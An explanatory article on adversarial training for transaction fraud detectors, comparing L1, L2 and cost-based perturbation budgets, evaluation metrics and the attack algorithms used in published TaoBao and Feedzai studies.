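# Adversarial training for fraud detection: does robustness to L1 and L2 perturbations cost clean-data performance?

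## Fraud detectors, adversarial examples and the measures of performance

A fraud detector is a model that estimates how likely each transaction is to be fraudulent. Banks, card processors and online marketplaces depend on such models because fraud is rare and checking every transaction by hand would cost too much. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts worldwide losses from card payment fraud at $33.41 billion in 2024. Fraudsters benefit from knowing which transactions get through, and a small change to a transaction is sometimes enough to turn a high score into a low one. Adversarial training is a widespread defence. The operator alters transactions so that they fool the model, then trains the model on them, usually along with clean data, meaning transactions as recorded. In image recognition, where the method comes from, a model trained this way often does worse on ordinary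 images than the model it replaces. It is less settled whether adversarial training also makes fraud detectors do worse on clean data.

### From features to an alert

A fraud detector takes a row of numbers, called features, such as the amount, the time and the number of purchases on the same card since yesterday. It outputs a score, typically between 0 and 1. The operator sets a threshold, and every transaction that scores above it raises an alert. The operator can then block the payment or pass it to an investigator. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also flags more payments by honest customers.

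In *Securing the Deep Fraud Detector in Large-Scale E-Commerce Platform* (2019), Guo, Li and colleagues studied the detector running at TaoBao, the Alibaba group's Chinese marketplace. In the fraud it targets, a seller pays a service to simulate purchases, which makes an item look popular and raises its ranking. Many of the detector's features count how often the buyer interacted with each category of goods over a past period, normally 30 days, for instance by adding items to the shopping cart. There are also features the buyer cannot change, such as suspicion scores that the platform derives from past records. A neural network combines the features into a score, and a suitable alert threshold is around 0.9.

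*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023), from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, studies payments made with somebody else's credit card. Its detector uses about 250 features built by specialists, many of them running totals such as the number of transactions on a card in the last 24 hours. The model is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. It adds up the outputs of many small trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it.

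### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, distinguish poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data, from evasion, where the attacker leaves the model alone and changes the transaction. They regard evasion as the main danger in fraud detection because a bank's training data is hard to reach and too large for a few fraudsters to influence. A crude form of evasion is to try many transactions with stolen cards, accepting that some cards will be blocked, and learn from the rest what passes. Guo and colleagues print part of a script from a malicious service that browses unrelated items before the fake purchase, so that the buyer looks like a human shopper.

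An adversarial example is an input that a model misclassifies because an attacker has made a small change to it. If the model classifies a transaction x correctly, the attacker's changes to its features form a list δ, called the perturbation. The altered transaction x + δ is an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and the size of δ is within a fixed perturbation budget q. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fraud that goes undetected because its amount is 101 euros instead of 100.

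A fraudster wants only one kind of error, fraud classified as legitimate, so Guo and colleagues define the attack as finding the perturbation δ within the budget that minimizes the fraud score of x + δ. Whether this lets the fraud through depends on the detector's threshold. Lowering the score from 0.97 to 0.88 evades a threshold of 0.9 but not one of 0.5. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021) describes attacks on a fraud detector in production, for which the researchers had to add an adjustable threshold to algorithms from image recognition.

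A norm measures the size of δ by turning its list of changes into a single number. If the attacker adds 3 to the first of four features and 4 to the third, then δ = (3, 0, 4, 0).

- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes: 3 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 7.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes: √(9 + 16) = 5.
- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one feature: 4.

With q = 6, this perturbation exceeds an L1 budget but fits within an L2 budget, so a value of q is meaningful only when the norm is specified. The norms also rank perturbations differently. If the attacker spreads the same seven units over seven features, one unit each, the L1 norm is still 7, but the L2 norm falls to about 2.6 and the L∞ norm to 1.

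### Adversarial training

Research on adversarial examples grew quickly after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made networks misclassify images by changing them in ways a person can hardly see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a fast way to compute such changes and trained networks on clean and altered images in equal parts. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this training procedure the general form that most later work uses.

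Ordinary training looks for the model weights w that make the average loss as small as possible. The loss L is a number that grows as the score moves away from the true label. For a fraud, the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the score, so a fraud that scores 0.97 has a loss of 0.03, and one that scores 0.5 a loss of 0.69. Adversarial training replaces the loss on the recorded transaction with the worst loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause:

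min over w of E [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ q of L(w; x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the true label, ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation in the chosen norm, and E is the average over transactions. The inner maximisation is the attack. For a fraud, raising the loss is equivalent to lowering the score, so this is the same attacker's search described in the previous paragraphs. The outer minimisation is the training. In practice the two alternate. Each step perturbs a batch of examples against the current model, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed batch. The next step computes fresh perturbations, because the old ones may no longer work against the updated weights. With q = 0 the formula reduces to ordinary training.

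The formula contains no separate term for clean data. The unperturbed transaction is only one of the points within its perturbation budget, and the weights that do best in the worst case need not be the ones that do best on transactions as recorded. In an early experiment, though, Goodfellow and colleagues reported that adversarial training lowered their network's error on clean handwritten digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Mądry and colleagues then trained against a much stronger attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Their network's accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of network after ordinary training. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) later proved, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, that for some classification problems no model can be both highly accurate and robust.

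Researchers have since come to expect adversarial training to reduce performance on clean data. Lunghi and colleagues assume the same for fraud detection without measuring it themselves, and warn that a defence may reduce accuracy without any benefit when there is no attacker. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), however, finds no consensus on the cause and mentions that current training methods may be responsible.

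### Measuring detection when fraud is rare

Accuracy, the share of examples that a model classifies correctly, is the usual measure for image classifiers, but it is close to useless for fraud detection because fraud is rare. TaoBao's test data has roughly one fraud for every 30 benign transactions. At that ratio, a model that never raises an alert catches no fraud but classifies 30 of every 31 transactions correctly, an accuracy of 96.8%. The same model would reach 98.8% on the Feedzai data, where the fraud rate is 1.2%, and 99.8% on a public dataset of card payments used by Zeng and colleagues, where the rate is 0.17%.

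Accuracy also changes little when a good model gets worse, and this problem matters more here. Suppose a detector raises 1,000 alerts on the 31,000 transactions and 890 of them are frauds. Its accuracy is 99.3%. If only 850 of its 1,000 alerts are frauds after adversarial training, the detector misses 40 more frauds and flags 40 more legitimate transactions, but its accuracy falls only to 99.0%.

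Precision and recall show the damage. Precision is the share of alerts that are frauds, or TP / (TP + FP), where TP counts the frauds that raise an alert and FP the benign transactions that do. Recall is the share of frauds that raise an alert, TP / (TP + FN), where FN counts the frauds the detector misses. In the example both fall from 0.89 to 0.85. They are equal because the number of alerts equals the number of frauds, and Guo and colleagues choose the alert threshold at TaoBao by exactly this rule. (Their definition speaks of true and false positive rates where it should speak of counts. Taken literally, that would give the precision for a test set that is half fraud, but it is probably just loose wording.)

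Precision and recall both change with the threshold. Average precision (AP) summarizes them across all thresholds as the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. If a detector ranks five transactions by score and the frauds come first, second and fifth, the precision at each fraud is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, and AP is their mean, 0.87. A perfect ranking has an AP of 1. Random scores give an AP near the fraud rate, about 0.03 at one fraud per 30 benign transactions, so AP figures from datasets with very different fraud rates are hard to compare. Zeng and colleagues use the same kind of summary, which they call PR-AUC, as their main measure. Because AP averages over all thresholds, it can misrepresent performance at the one in use. Guo and colleagues point out that the attack with the lowest AP may not be the one that most often evades detection at the deployed threshold.

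The other common summary is ROC AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate (the share of benign transactions that raise an alert). ROC AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen benign transaction, so random scores give 0.5 whatever the fraud rate. Its weakness is that most of the area lies at false-positive rates too high for any fraud team to handle. In the example, a false-positive rate of 10% means 3,000 false alerts for at most 1,000 true ones.

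Partial AUC therefore measures only the area under the left edge of the curve. Melo and colleagues stop at a false-positive rate of 1% because, they say, fraud teams work at low rates to limit the number of alerts. Divided by its largest possible value, this area is the average recall over false-positive rates from 0 to 1%. Before hardening, the Feedzai detector had a normalised partial AUC of 0.42 and a recall of 0.58 at the 1% mark. If 1.2% of transactions are fraudulent, the detector at that mark catches roughly 700 frauds and raises 990 false alerts per 100,000 transactions. Ordinary image classifiers make far fewer mistakes, so a drop in their performance is not directly comparable with a drop from 0.42.

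### Clean performance, performance under attack and the effect of hardening

Any of these measures can describe a detector on clean data or on data that an attacker has altered. How well the detector does on clean data is one question, how well it does under attack is another, and what adversarial training changes in either is a third. Answering all of them takes four numbers. The CIFAR-10 experiment supplies a compact set, as given in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019):

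| | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The difference between the rows is the effect of hardening, a loss of 7.9 points on clean images and a gain of 42.3 points under attack. The difference between the columns is the harm an attack does to one particular model. The two are easy to confuse because writers call both a "drop". Melo and colleagues report in one sentence that their method prevents drops of about 30% under moderate attacks and reduces performance by less than 7% when there is no attack. The 30% is the harm an attack does to the original detector, and only the loss of less than 7% results from hardening.

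Many papers also report an attack success rate, which in fraud work is usually the share of frauds the detector would otherwise have caught that get through after the attacker alters them. This rate does not count false alerts, so a useless detector that flags every transaction has an attack success rate of zero. Robustness figures therefore mean little without figures for performance on clean data.

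The clean figures also matter more from day to day, because any loss on clean data affects the operator whether or not anybody attacks. The operator therefore needs to know whether a detector hardened against L1 and L2 perturbations must lose clean performance, and how much. At TaoBao, Guo and colleagues found almost no loss, with an average precision of 0.892 before hardening and 0.890 after. At Feedzai, Melo and colleagues measured a loss of 4 to 7% in partial AUC, using a budget defined on a custom scale of costs to the fraudster.

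## What L1 and L2 budgets mean for transaction data

TaoBao's hardened detector had to withstand fraudsters who add a few dozen browsing records to an account before a fake purchase, while Feedzai's faced fraudsters who change a payment's amount, timing or even the stolen card. Because the two detectors protect against different attacks, their losses on clean data are hard to compare without knowing what each budget lets the attacker do.

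### The TaoBao detector

A fake purchase may look like an ordinary order, so Guo and colleagues also give the detector a list of the buyer's recent interaction counts for each category of goods. Adding an item to the cart or marking it as a favourite is one interaction. A buyer with twelve interactions for shoes and none for furniture has a 12 in the shoe position and a 0 in the furniture position. Fraudulent buyers tend to have different patterns of interest from honest ones, but they can change the pattern by browsing.

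The detector's other inputs include prices and suspicion scores. The scores come from label propagation, which spreads known labels along the links of a graph, in this case past transactions between users and items. Guo and colleagues treat all of these inputs as fixed. They say that prices are hard to change in practice, and that slight price changes had a negligible effect in their tests. The assumption also looks reasonable for the suspicion scores, at least over a short period, because browsing adds no transactions to the graph.

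Letting the attacker rewrite the account's history is less common. Zeng and colleagues list historical account attributes and the platform's internal risk scores among the things a fraudster cannot freely modify. That is sensible for a stolen card, because the history belongs to the victim. But a fake buyer on TaoBao controls the account and can create whatever history seems useful.

The detector turns these inputs into a score in four steps:

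1. It replaces each count x by log(x + 1) / log M, where M is the largest number of interactions in the training data. This squeezes the counts into a range from 0 to about 1.
2. A "cross layer" combines the counts of different categories, so that the network can respond to unusual combinations as well as to single counts.
3. The result joins the fixed features and passes through several hidden layers. Each unit in these layers computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative.
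4. The last hidden layer produces two numbers, z₀ for benign and z₁ for fraud, and the fraud score is e^z₁ / (e^z₀ + e^z₁).

At an alert threshold of 0.9, a transaction raises an alert when z₁ exceeds z₀ by about 2.2. The attacker has to bring the difference below that.

### Which perturbations the budget allows

Guo and colleagues let the attacker choose any perturbation δ from the set

{ δ : every δᵢ is a whole number, δᵢ ≥ 0, ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ q }

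where δᵢ is the number of records added in category i and p is 1 or 2, depending on the norm. The entries are whole numbers because nobody can add half an item to a cart. They are non-negative because a script can easily create records, while removing them is less practical (the attacks would also work with removals, after a small change).

Under the L1 norm, the size of δ is the number of records the attacker adds. An L1 budget of 30 allows 30 extra actions before the fake purchase, which is not many for an automated service. TaoBao's experts estimate that malicious platforms can generate around 200,000 visits a day and promote over 1,000 items.

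Guo and colleagues rejected two other common norms. The L0 norm counts the categories that change, regardless of how much each one changes, so an L0 budget of 1 would let the attacker add a million records to a single category. The L∞ norm measures only the largest change. Since the entries are whole numbers, the smallest useful L∞ budget is 1, which already lets the attacker add a record in every category on the site, while real buyers interact with only a few.

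This is a good argument against L0 and L∞, but it supports L1 better than L2, because the L2 norm does not measure effort. Under an L2 budget of 6, the squared changes may add up to 36. The first record added to a category uses 1 of those 36 units and the sixth uses 11, although both take the script the same effort to add. An L2 budget is easier to defend as a limit on how conspicuous the new history may be, because records use up the budget faster when they are concentrated in one category.

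### How the L1 and L2 sets overlap

For adversarial training, Guo and colleagues used an L1 budget of 30 and an L2 budget of 6. How much each allows depends on how the attacker distributes the records:

| Records added to each chosen category | Most records under L1, q = 30 | Most records under L2, q = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 (in 30 categories) | 36 (in 36 categories) |
| 2 | 30 (in 15) | 18 (in 9) |
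| 3 | 30 (in 10) | 12 (in 4) |
| 6 | 30 (in 5) | 6 (in 1) |
| 30 | 30 (in 1) | none |

Each budget allows some perturbations that the other does not. Thirty-six records in 36 different categories fit the L2 budget but exceed the L1 budget. Seven records in one category exceed the L2 budget but use less than a quarter of the L1 budget. Many perturbations fit both budgets, including 30 records in 30 different categories, which have an L2 norm of √30, or about 5.5.

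Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1*, give the general condition for such a partial overlap when changes can be of any size. With d features, an L1 budget ε₁ and an L2 budget ε₂, neither set contains the other if ε₂ < ε₁ < √d · ε₂. An L1 budget of 30 and an L2 budget of 6 meet this condition with more than 25 features.

Restricting changes to whole numbers makes the L2 set much smaller than this formula suggests. If fractions were possible, an attacker could change each of 400 features by 0.3, for an L2 norm of 6 and a total change of 120. With whole numbers, the smallest change is 1, so an L2 budget of q allows a total change of at most q² records, however many categories there are. The L1 set therefore contains the entire L2 set if the L1 budget is at least the square of the L2 budget.

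The rule affects how to interpret the TaoBao tests, which also use L2 budgets of 4 and 5. These budgets allow at most 16 and 25 records, so every perturbation they permit is in the L1 set with q = 30. A hardened detector that withstands an L2 attack with q = 5 has not been tested outside the L1 budget used in its training. An L2 attack with q = 6 can exceed that budget, but only by spreading more than 30 records very thinly.

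The results for the original detector, before hardening, show how misleading the raw values of q can be. Guo and colleagues took 1,000 frauds with no recorded interactions and 1,000 with some, and measured how often an attack got them past the deployed threshold. The table gives the success rates of their search-based attack, ordered by the largest number of records each budget allows:

| Budget | Most records allowed | Success, no prior interactions | Success, some prior interactions |
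|---|---|---|---|
| L1, q = 10 | 10 | 19.3% | 28.7% |
| L2, q = 4 | 16 | 59.7% | 45.0% |
| L1, q = 20 | 20 | 84.9% | 54.1% |
| L2, q = 5 | 25 | 89.8% | 61.4% |
| L1, q = 30 | 30 | 97.8% | 66.4% |
| L2, q = 6 | 36 | 98.7% | 71.0% |

Both columns rise at every step, even though the norm changes each time. Any reasonably good attack would produce some of these increases, because the L1 set with q = 20 contains the L2 set with q = 4, and the L1 set with q = 30 contains the L2 set with q = 5. The other steps are between sets that only partly overlap, so the order there is an empirical result. That order is consistent with an attacker who gains most by adding single records to many categories. If so, the L1 and L2 attacks on TaoBao are more alike than the different norms would lead one to expect.

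That may not hold for other data or norms. When Croce and Hein attacked normally trained networks separately under an L1 and an L∞ budget, none of the adversarial examples found under one budget fell within the other.

### The effect of the logarithm

The budget limits changes to the raw counts, but the network receives their logarithms, so the effect of adding one record depends on how many the category already holds. Adding one record to an empty category raises its normalised value by log 2 / log M. Adding one to a category that already holds 99 raises it by log(101/100) / log M. The first increase is about 70 times the second (0.693 / 0.00995), whatever the value of M, which Guo and colleagues do not report.

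For the same reason, an attacker can change the input more by spreading records across categories. Adding 30 records to one empty category raises the normalised values by log 31 / log M, or 3.4 / log M. Adding one record to each of 30 empty categories raises them by a total of 20.8 / log M, six times as much. How far the score falls still depends on the weights the network gives to each category.

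Of the fraudulent transactions, 66.8% come from buyers with no recorded interactions in any category, compared with 3.9% of the benign ones. TaoBao's experts attribute most of these frauds to cheap bots and simple scripts. At one fraud per 30 benign transactions, a blank history alone would raise the probability of fraud from about 3% to 36%. A fraudster can remove this valuable clue by adding interactions to the blank account, and the detector then sees a history that consists entirely of the perturbation.

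Guo and colleagues tried training one classifier for blank histories and another for the rest. This brought little improvement and made the system more vulnerable. They do not explain why, but a fraudster could presumably change which classifier is used by adding a single record.

The logarithm cannot fully explain why blank accounts are so easy to disguise at large budgets. Frauds with some history also have many empty categories, so an attacker can change their inputs just as much. With only ten extra records, blank accounts are harder to disguise: the attack succeeds on 19.3% of them, against 28.7% of frauds with some history. A plausible explanation is that ten records are too few to pass for an ordinary shopper and 30 are enough, even though benign buyers with any history average 208.

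The size of a perturbation relative to the existing history is also a poor guide to its effect. Frauds with some history average 377 interactions, so Guo and colleagues describe an L1 budget of 20 as a distortion of only about 5%. But if such a buyer's 377 records were spread evenly over ten categories, adding one record to each of 20 empty categories would increase the sum of the normalised values by 38%.

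A budget on the normalised values would have the opposite fault. Zeng and colleagues set theirs this way, with an L∞ limit of 0.1 on preprocessed features. For a numerical feature in their benchmark, that is a tenth of a standard deviation. On TaoBao's scale, if M were 1,000, a step of 0.1 would take an empty category to about 1 record and a category with 99 records to nearly 200. The two changes are the same size in the network's input, but one takes a single click and the other about a hundred. A budget on raw counts is closer to the attacker's effort, so it seems the better choice if the aim is to describe what a fraudster can manage.

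### Feedzai's budget of costs

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that cost should replace distance entirely for tabular data such as transactions. In image recognition, a small distance is supposed to mean that a person would not notice the change. It is unclear what that would mean for a payment switched from an Android phone to an iPhone. A fraudster who gets $2,000 through instead of $200 will not mind if the change is noticeable, but is limited by how much it costs to make.

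Melo and colleagues built Feedzai's budget on this principle. They interviewed fraud experts about the relative difficulty of different changes, gave each a cost, and scaled the costs so that the most expensive combination adds up to 100:

| Change to the transaction | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | up to 26 |
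| A new card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| A completely different card | 49 |

Changing a transaction's amount uses budget in proportion to the logarithm of the factor by which the amount changes. If cutting the amount to 2% of its original value uses the full 26, the formula implies that a fivefold increase uses about 11, and that halving or doubling the amount uses between 4 and 5. For changes to the time, the budget used grows with the logarithm of the shift in milliseconds. If a shift of a week uses 18, an hour uses about 13 and a minute about 10. Melo and colleagues call the values well motivated but illustrative.

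The total resembles a weighted L1 norm, which multiplies each absolute change by a weight before adding them up. Kireev and colleagues consider costs that add up over features and, to make adversarial training fast enough, replace the set of affordable changes with a weighted L1 set that contains it. Feedzai's cost of changing the amount is exactly a weighted L1 distance if the amount is measured on a logarithmic scale. A flat fee for changing a category also fits, after the usual encoding with one column per possible value. The cost of a time shift does not fit, because a two-hour shift costs hardly more than a one-hour shift.

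Each further change to the same feature uses up more of TaoBao's L2 budget than the one before, but less of Feedzai's budget, which is logarithmic. Under Feedzai's budget, a fraudster who has already altered the time or the amount therefore has an incentive to alter it a lot.

Raising the Feedzai budget can also suddenly allow a new kind of change. A budget of 30 rules out any change of card. A budget of 65, which Melo and colleagues also use, allows a completely different card, with 16 units left over. Raising TaoBao's L1 budget by one only allows one more record of the same kind.

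Both detectors apply the same limit to every fraud. Kireev and colleagues also propose a limit that rises with the fraudster's potential gain, so that a fraudster can spend more on a $2,000 fraud than on a $200 one. The defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a detector that is robust at the estimated costs is also robust if the real costs are higher.

### Carrying raw changes into aggregate features

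In card fraud, most of the fields that a fraudster can change are not the ones the model relies on. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), a paper on attacking card fraud detectors, separates raw features from aggregated features. Raw features include the amount, the card brand and the merchant's country. Aggregated features summarise several transactions on the same card or at the same payment terminal.

An attack that edits the aggregates directly can produce a combination of values that no real payment would create. Melo and colleagues give the example of the number of transactions on a card in the last 24 hours. An attack might change it from 5 to 12 with a single edit, but a real fraudster would have to move or create seven other transactions, each of which would change further aggregates. Lunghi and colleagues consider it extremely hard, and sometimes impossible, to find real transactions that reproduce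 such an attack. Fraudsters also cannot see some aggregates, such as the recent number of frauds at a terminal.

Feedzai's method therefore perturbs the transaction's raw fields, measures the size of the change there, and then recomputes everything that depends on the changed fields before the model scores the result. Some of these updates are simple arithmetic. Suppose a card's payments over the last hour total 1,200, including the current payment of 100. If the fraudster lowers that payment to 50, the total becomes 1,150, and any ratio or average based on the total has to change as well.

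A shift in time is harder, because different transactions now fall within the last hour or the last day. Recalculating exactly would be too slow inside the training loop, so Melo and colleagues use two approximations. For busy groups, such as all payments to a large online shop in a month, they assume one payment makes little difference and look up the average value for the new hour. For small groups, such as the payments on one card, they train a regression model to predict the new values from the original features and the delay. Some of these predictions were poor, so they dropped the affected features after checking that the detector did not get significantly worse without them.

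Changing cards resets the count of recent transactions on the card to 1 and the other card-based totals to their starting values. The change counts as 33 units, no matter how many features it affects.

In TaoBao's detector, one browsing action adds one to one count, so an L1 budget of 30 can change at most 30 of the network's inputs, and the purchase itself stays the same. At Feedzai, a single change to a raw field can alter dozens of the model's roughly 250 features, and the budget does not limit how much those features change.

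## How the L1 and L2 attacks are computed

The operator has to find the perturbation within the attacker's budget that lowers the fraud score most. Trying them all is infeasible, because with 100 categories there are about 43 trillion ways to distribute ten extra browsing records. Guo and colleagues therefore designed three attacks that search only a small part of these possibilities: a fast one for training and two slower ones for testing.

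Training needs a fast attack because each model update requires new adversarial examples. TaoBao's detector was trained on 30,000 batches of 500 transactions, about half of them frauds. If hardening followed the same schedule, with one adversarial example per fraud, it required about 7.5 million examples. At 100 seconds each, generating them one at a time would take about 24 years. The test set contains fewer than 10,000 frauds, and the model does not change during testing, so the operator can spend minutes on each.

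Testing needs a strong attack because a weak one makes a model look more robust than it is, especially if the model was trained against it. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes image classifiers trained against a one-step attack. Around the 13th pass through the training data, their accuracy under that attack suddenly rose, while their accuracy under a ten-step attack collapsed.

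More steps do not always prevent this. *Mind the box* (2021) reports the same failure on CIFAR-10 photographs with a ten-step L1 attack that changed only 1% of the inputs at each step. The network resisted that attack even on test images but failed completely against a stronger one. This could also happen on TaoBao, where the training attack changes a single count at each step. A common precaution is to test with an attack that uses much more computation than the training attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), for instance, uses one gradient computation per training step and a test attack with 50 steps and ten restarts.

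### The fast attack

Guo and colleagues call their training attack the Iterative Fast Coordinate Method (IFCM). Each coordinate is the interaction count for one category of goods. The attack uses the gradient, which lists the partial derivative of the fraud score with respect to each count. A derivative of -0.02 means the score is falling at a rate of 0.02 per added record. A neural network can compute all these derivatives in a single backward pass, the same kind of calculation that training uses to adjust the weights.

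Under an L1 budget of q, the attack works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for the transaction as it stands, including any records already added.
2. Find the category with the most negative derivative.
3. If no derivative is negative, stop.
4. Otherwise, add one record to that category.
5. Repeat until the number of added records reaches q.

Every record uses one unit of an L1 budget, so the attack only has to compare the estimated reductions in score.

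Recomputing the gradient after each record is essential. Guo and colleagues tried a one-step attack that computes the gradient once and adds a record to each of the q most promising categories. With 30 records, 13.4% of the frauds with no prior interactions evaded the original detector under this attack, compared with 90.4% under IFCM. The effect of a record evidently depends heavily on which records are already there.

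Under an L2 budget, the amount of budget a record uses depends on where it goes. IFCM then chooses the category with the highest Value of Perturbation (VoP), the estimated reduction in score per unit of added norm:

VoPᵢ = −(∂f/∂xᵢ) / (√(‖δ‖₂² + 2δᵢ + 1) − ‖δ‖₂)

Here f is the fraud score, xᵢ the count in category i, and δᵢ the number of records the attack has already added there. One more record raises δᵢ² by 2δᵢ + 1, so the denominator is the increase in the L2 norm. The attack skips any record that would exceed the budget and stops when no remaining category has a positive VoP. Guo and colleagues took the idea from the knapsack problem, in which a simple way to fill a bag of limited capacity is to pack the items with the most value per unit of weight.

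Suppose there are two categories, the current perturbation is (2, 0), and the derivatives are -0.02 and -0.01. The L1 rule picks the first category because its derivative is more negative. For the L2 rule, the current norm is 2:

| Next record | New perturbation | New L2 norm | Added norm | VoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First category | (3, 0) | 3 | 1 | 0.02 / 1 = 0.020 |
| Second category | (2, 1) | √5 ≈ 2.236 | 0.236 | 0.01 / 0.236 ≈ 0.042 |

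The L2 rule picks the second category, although adding a record there lowers the score by only half as much as adding one to the first. It would pick the first only if the score's derivative for that category were more than 4.2 times as steep as for the second. As the total norm grows, this threshold approaches 2δᵢ + 1, which is 5 for a category that already has two added records.

The running times suggest that the L2 attack on TaoBao hardly ever adds two records to the same category. With L1 budgets of 10, 20 and 30, IFCM takes 0.037, 0.072 and 0.103 seconds per example, or about 3.5 milliseconds per record. With L2 budgets of 4, 5 and 6, it takes 0.057, 0.088 and 0.125 seconds. If the L2 attack takes as long per record as the L1 attack, it adds about 16, 25 and 36 records, the most those budgets allow. It can add that many only by putting every record in a different category.

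The L1 attack probably spreads its records across categories too. Because the detector takes logarithms of the counts, the derivative for an empty category halves once one record is added, if nothing else changes. This fits the earlier impression that the two attacks are very similar.

### The two test attacks

IFCM never takes back a record, so an early mistake stays in the final perturbation. Augmented Iterative Search (AIS), one of the two test attacks, can correct such mistakes. Under an L1 budget, it considers three kinds of change in a fixed order:

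1. Remove a record that it added earlier, if this lowers the fraud score. The removal also frees part of the budget.
2. Otherwise, move an added record from one category to another, which leaves the L1 norm unchanged.
3. Otherwise, add a record, if the budget allows.

AIS tries each kind of change in order. When it finds a kind that lowers the score, it makes the best change of that kind and returns to the first kind. It stops when no change lowers the score or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

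Moving records can matter when categories have a combined effect. Suppose the budget allows two records. A record in category A lowers the score by 0.03, and a record in B or C alone lowers it by 0.02, but records in both B and C lower it by 0.08. All other effects add up. IFCM adds a record to A, then one to B or C, for a total reduction of 0.05. AIS reaches the same point, then moves the record from A to whichever of B and C has no added record, for a reduction of 0.08. Such combined effects are plausible at TaoBao because the detector has a layer for combinations of categories.

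With many categories, there are too many possible moves to test them all. AIS therefore ranks removals and additions separately, takes the k best of each, and tests only the k² moves that combine them. In the example, k = 1 would not be enough, because removing A does more harm on its own than removing B or C, so AIS would never test a move that removes A.

The L2 version first tries changes that reduce the norm. These include some moves, such as going from (3, 0) to (2, 1), which keeps the number of records at three but reduces the L2 norm from 3 to 2.24. If no such change lowers the score, the attack ranks the other changes by reduction in score per unit of added norm, much as IFCM does.

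AIS runs the detector on each candidate and compares the scores, so it needs no gradients and measures the effect of a whole record, which IFCM only estimates. Guo and colleagues call it a black-box attack because it requires no knowledge of the network's architecture. Their claim that it is practical for real adversaries seems too strong, because AIS needs the exact fraud score of every candidate, and a fraudster would normally learn at most whether a transaction got through. This is no drawback for an operator testing its own detector, since an attacker with too much information makes the test conservative.

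The other test attack, Rounded Relaxation with Reparameterization (R3), temporarily drops the requirement that records be whole. It then looks for the best continuous perturbation by gradient descent. To stay within an L1 budget, it describes the perturbation by two unrestricted numbers per category, rᵢ and vᵢ:

δᵢ = q · (tanh(rᵢ) + 1)/2 · e^vᵢ / Σⱼ e^vⱼ

The last factor divides the budget into shares that add up to q. The middle factor lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of its share each category uses. The perturbation stays within the budget for any values of r and v, so an ordinary optimiser can adjust them without constraints. For an L2 budget, √(Σⱼ e^(2vⱼ)) replaces the sum in the denominator.

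Guo and colleagues chose this method because they considered it hard to project a perturbation back into an L1 or L2 budget after each step. Kireev and colleagues use existing algorithms to do this for a weighted L1 budget, so the method is mainly a convenience.

Finally, R3 rounds the result to whole records. It rounds an entry up if its fractional part exceeds a threshold and down otherwise, and sets the threshold so that the result uses as much of the budget as possible. With an L1 budget of 3, for example, the continuous solution (1.6, 0.9, 0.5) becomes (2, 1, 0).

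Rounding can undo much of the optimiser's work. Because of the logarithm, adding a tenth of a record to each of ten empty categories changes the network's inputs by about 38% more in total than adding one whole record to one empty category. The continuous search may therefore favour small fractions spread across many categories, which no real buyer could produce. AIS avoids this problem but can get stuck where no single change or tested move helps. Neither attack is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, so a detector that withstands both might still fail against a better search. Using both is useful because they are likely to fail in different places.

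### What the speed gives up

The table gives the success rates against the original detector for the 1,000 frauds with no prior interactions. The average time per example is in brackets.

| Budget | IFCM | AIS | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, q = 10 | 9.7% (0.037 s) | 19.3% (39.9 s) | 14.1% (143.9 s) |
| L1, q = 20 | 58.4% (0.072 s) | 84.9% (88.9 s) | 81.4% (147.4 s) |
| L1, q = 30 | 90.4% (0.103 s) | 97.8% (129.1 s) | 97.6% (161.2 s) |
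| L2, q = 4 | 23.7% (0.057 s) | 59.7% (74.4 s) | 28.8% (145.2 s) |
| L2, q = 5 | 78.4% (0.088 s) | 89.8% (103.8 s) | 72.0% (147.2 s) |
| L2, q = 6 | 96.5% (0.125 s) | 98.7% (137.9 s) | 94.5% (159.9 s) |

AIS takes more than 1,000 times as long as IFCM at every budget. Guo and colleagues warn that these times do not apply to large batches, because some attacks are easier to run in parallel than others. The gap is still wide enough to rule out AIS and R3 for training, and Guo and colleagues say that neither can generate millions of examples.

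IFCM falls furthest behind AIS at small budgets, where a few badly chosen records can decide whether an attack succeeds. With an L2 budget of 4, AIS succeeds two and a half times as often as IFCM. At the budgets Guo and colleagues used for adversarial training (L1 with q = 30 and L2 with q = 6), IFCM's success rate is within eight percentage points of AIS's. For frauds with some prior interactions, IFCM is never more than six points behind.

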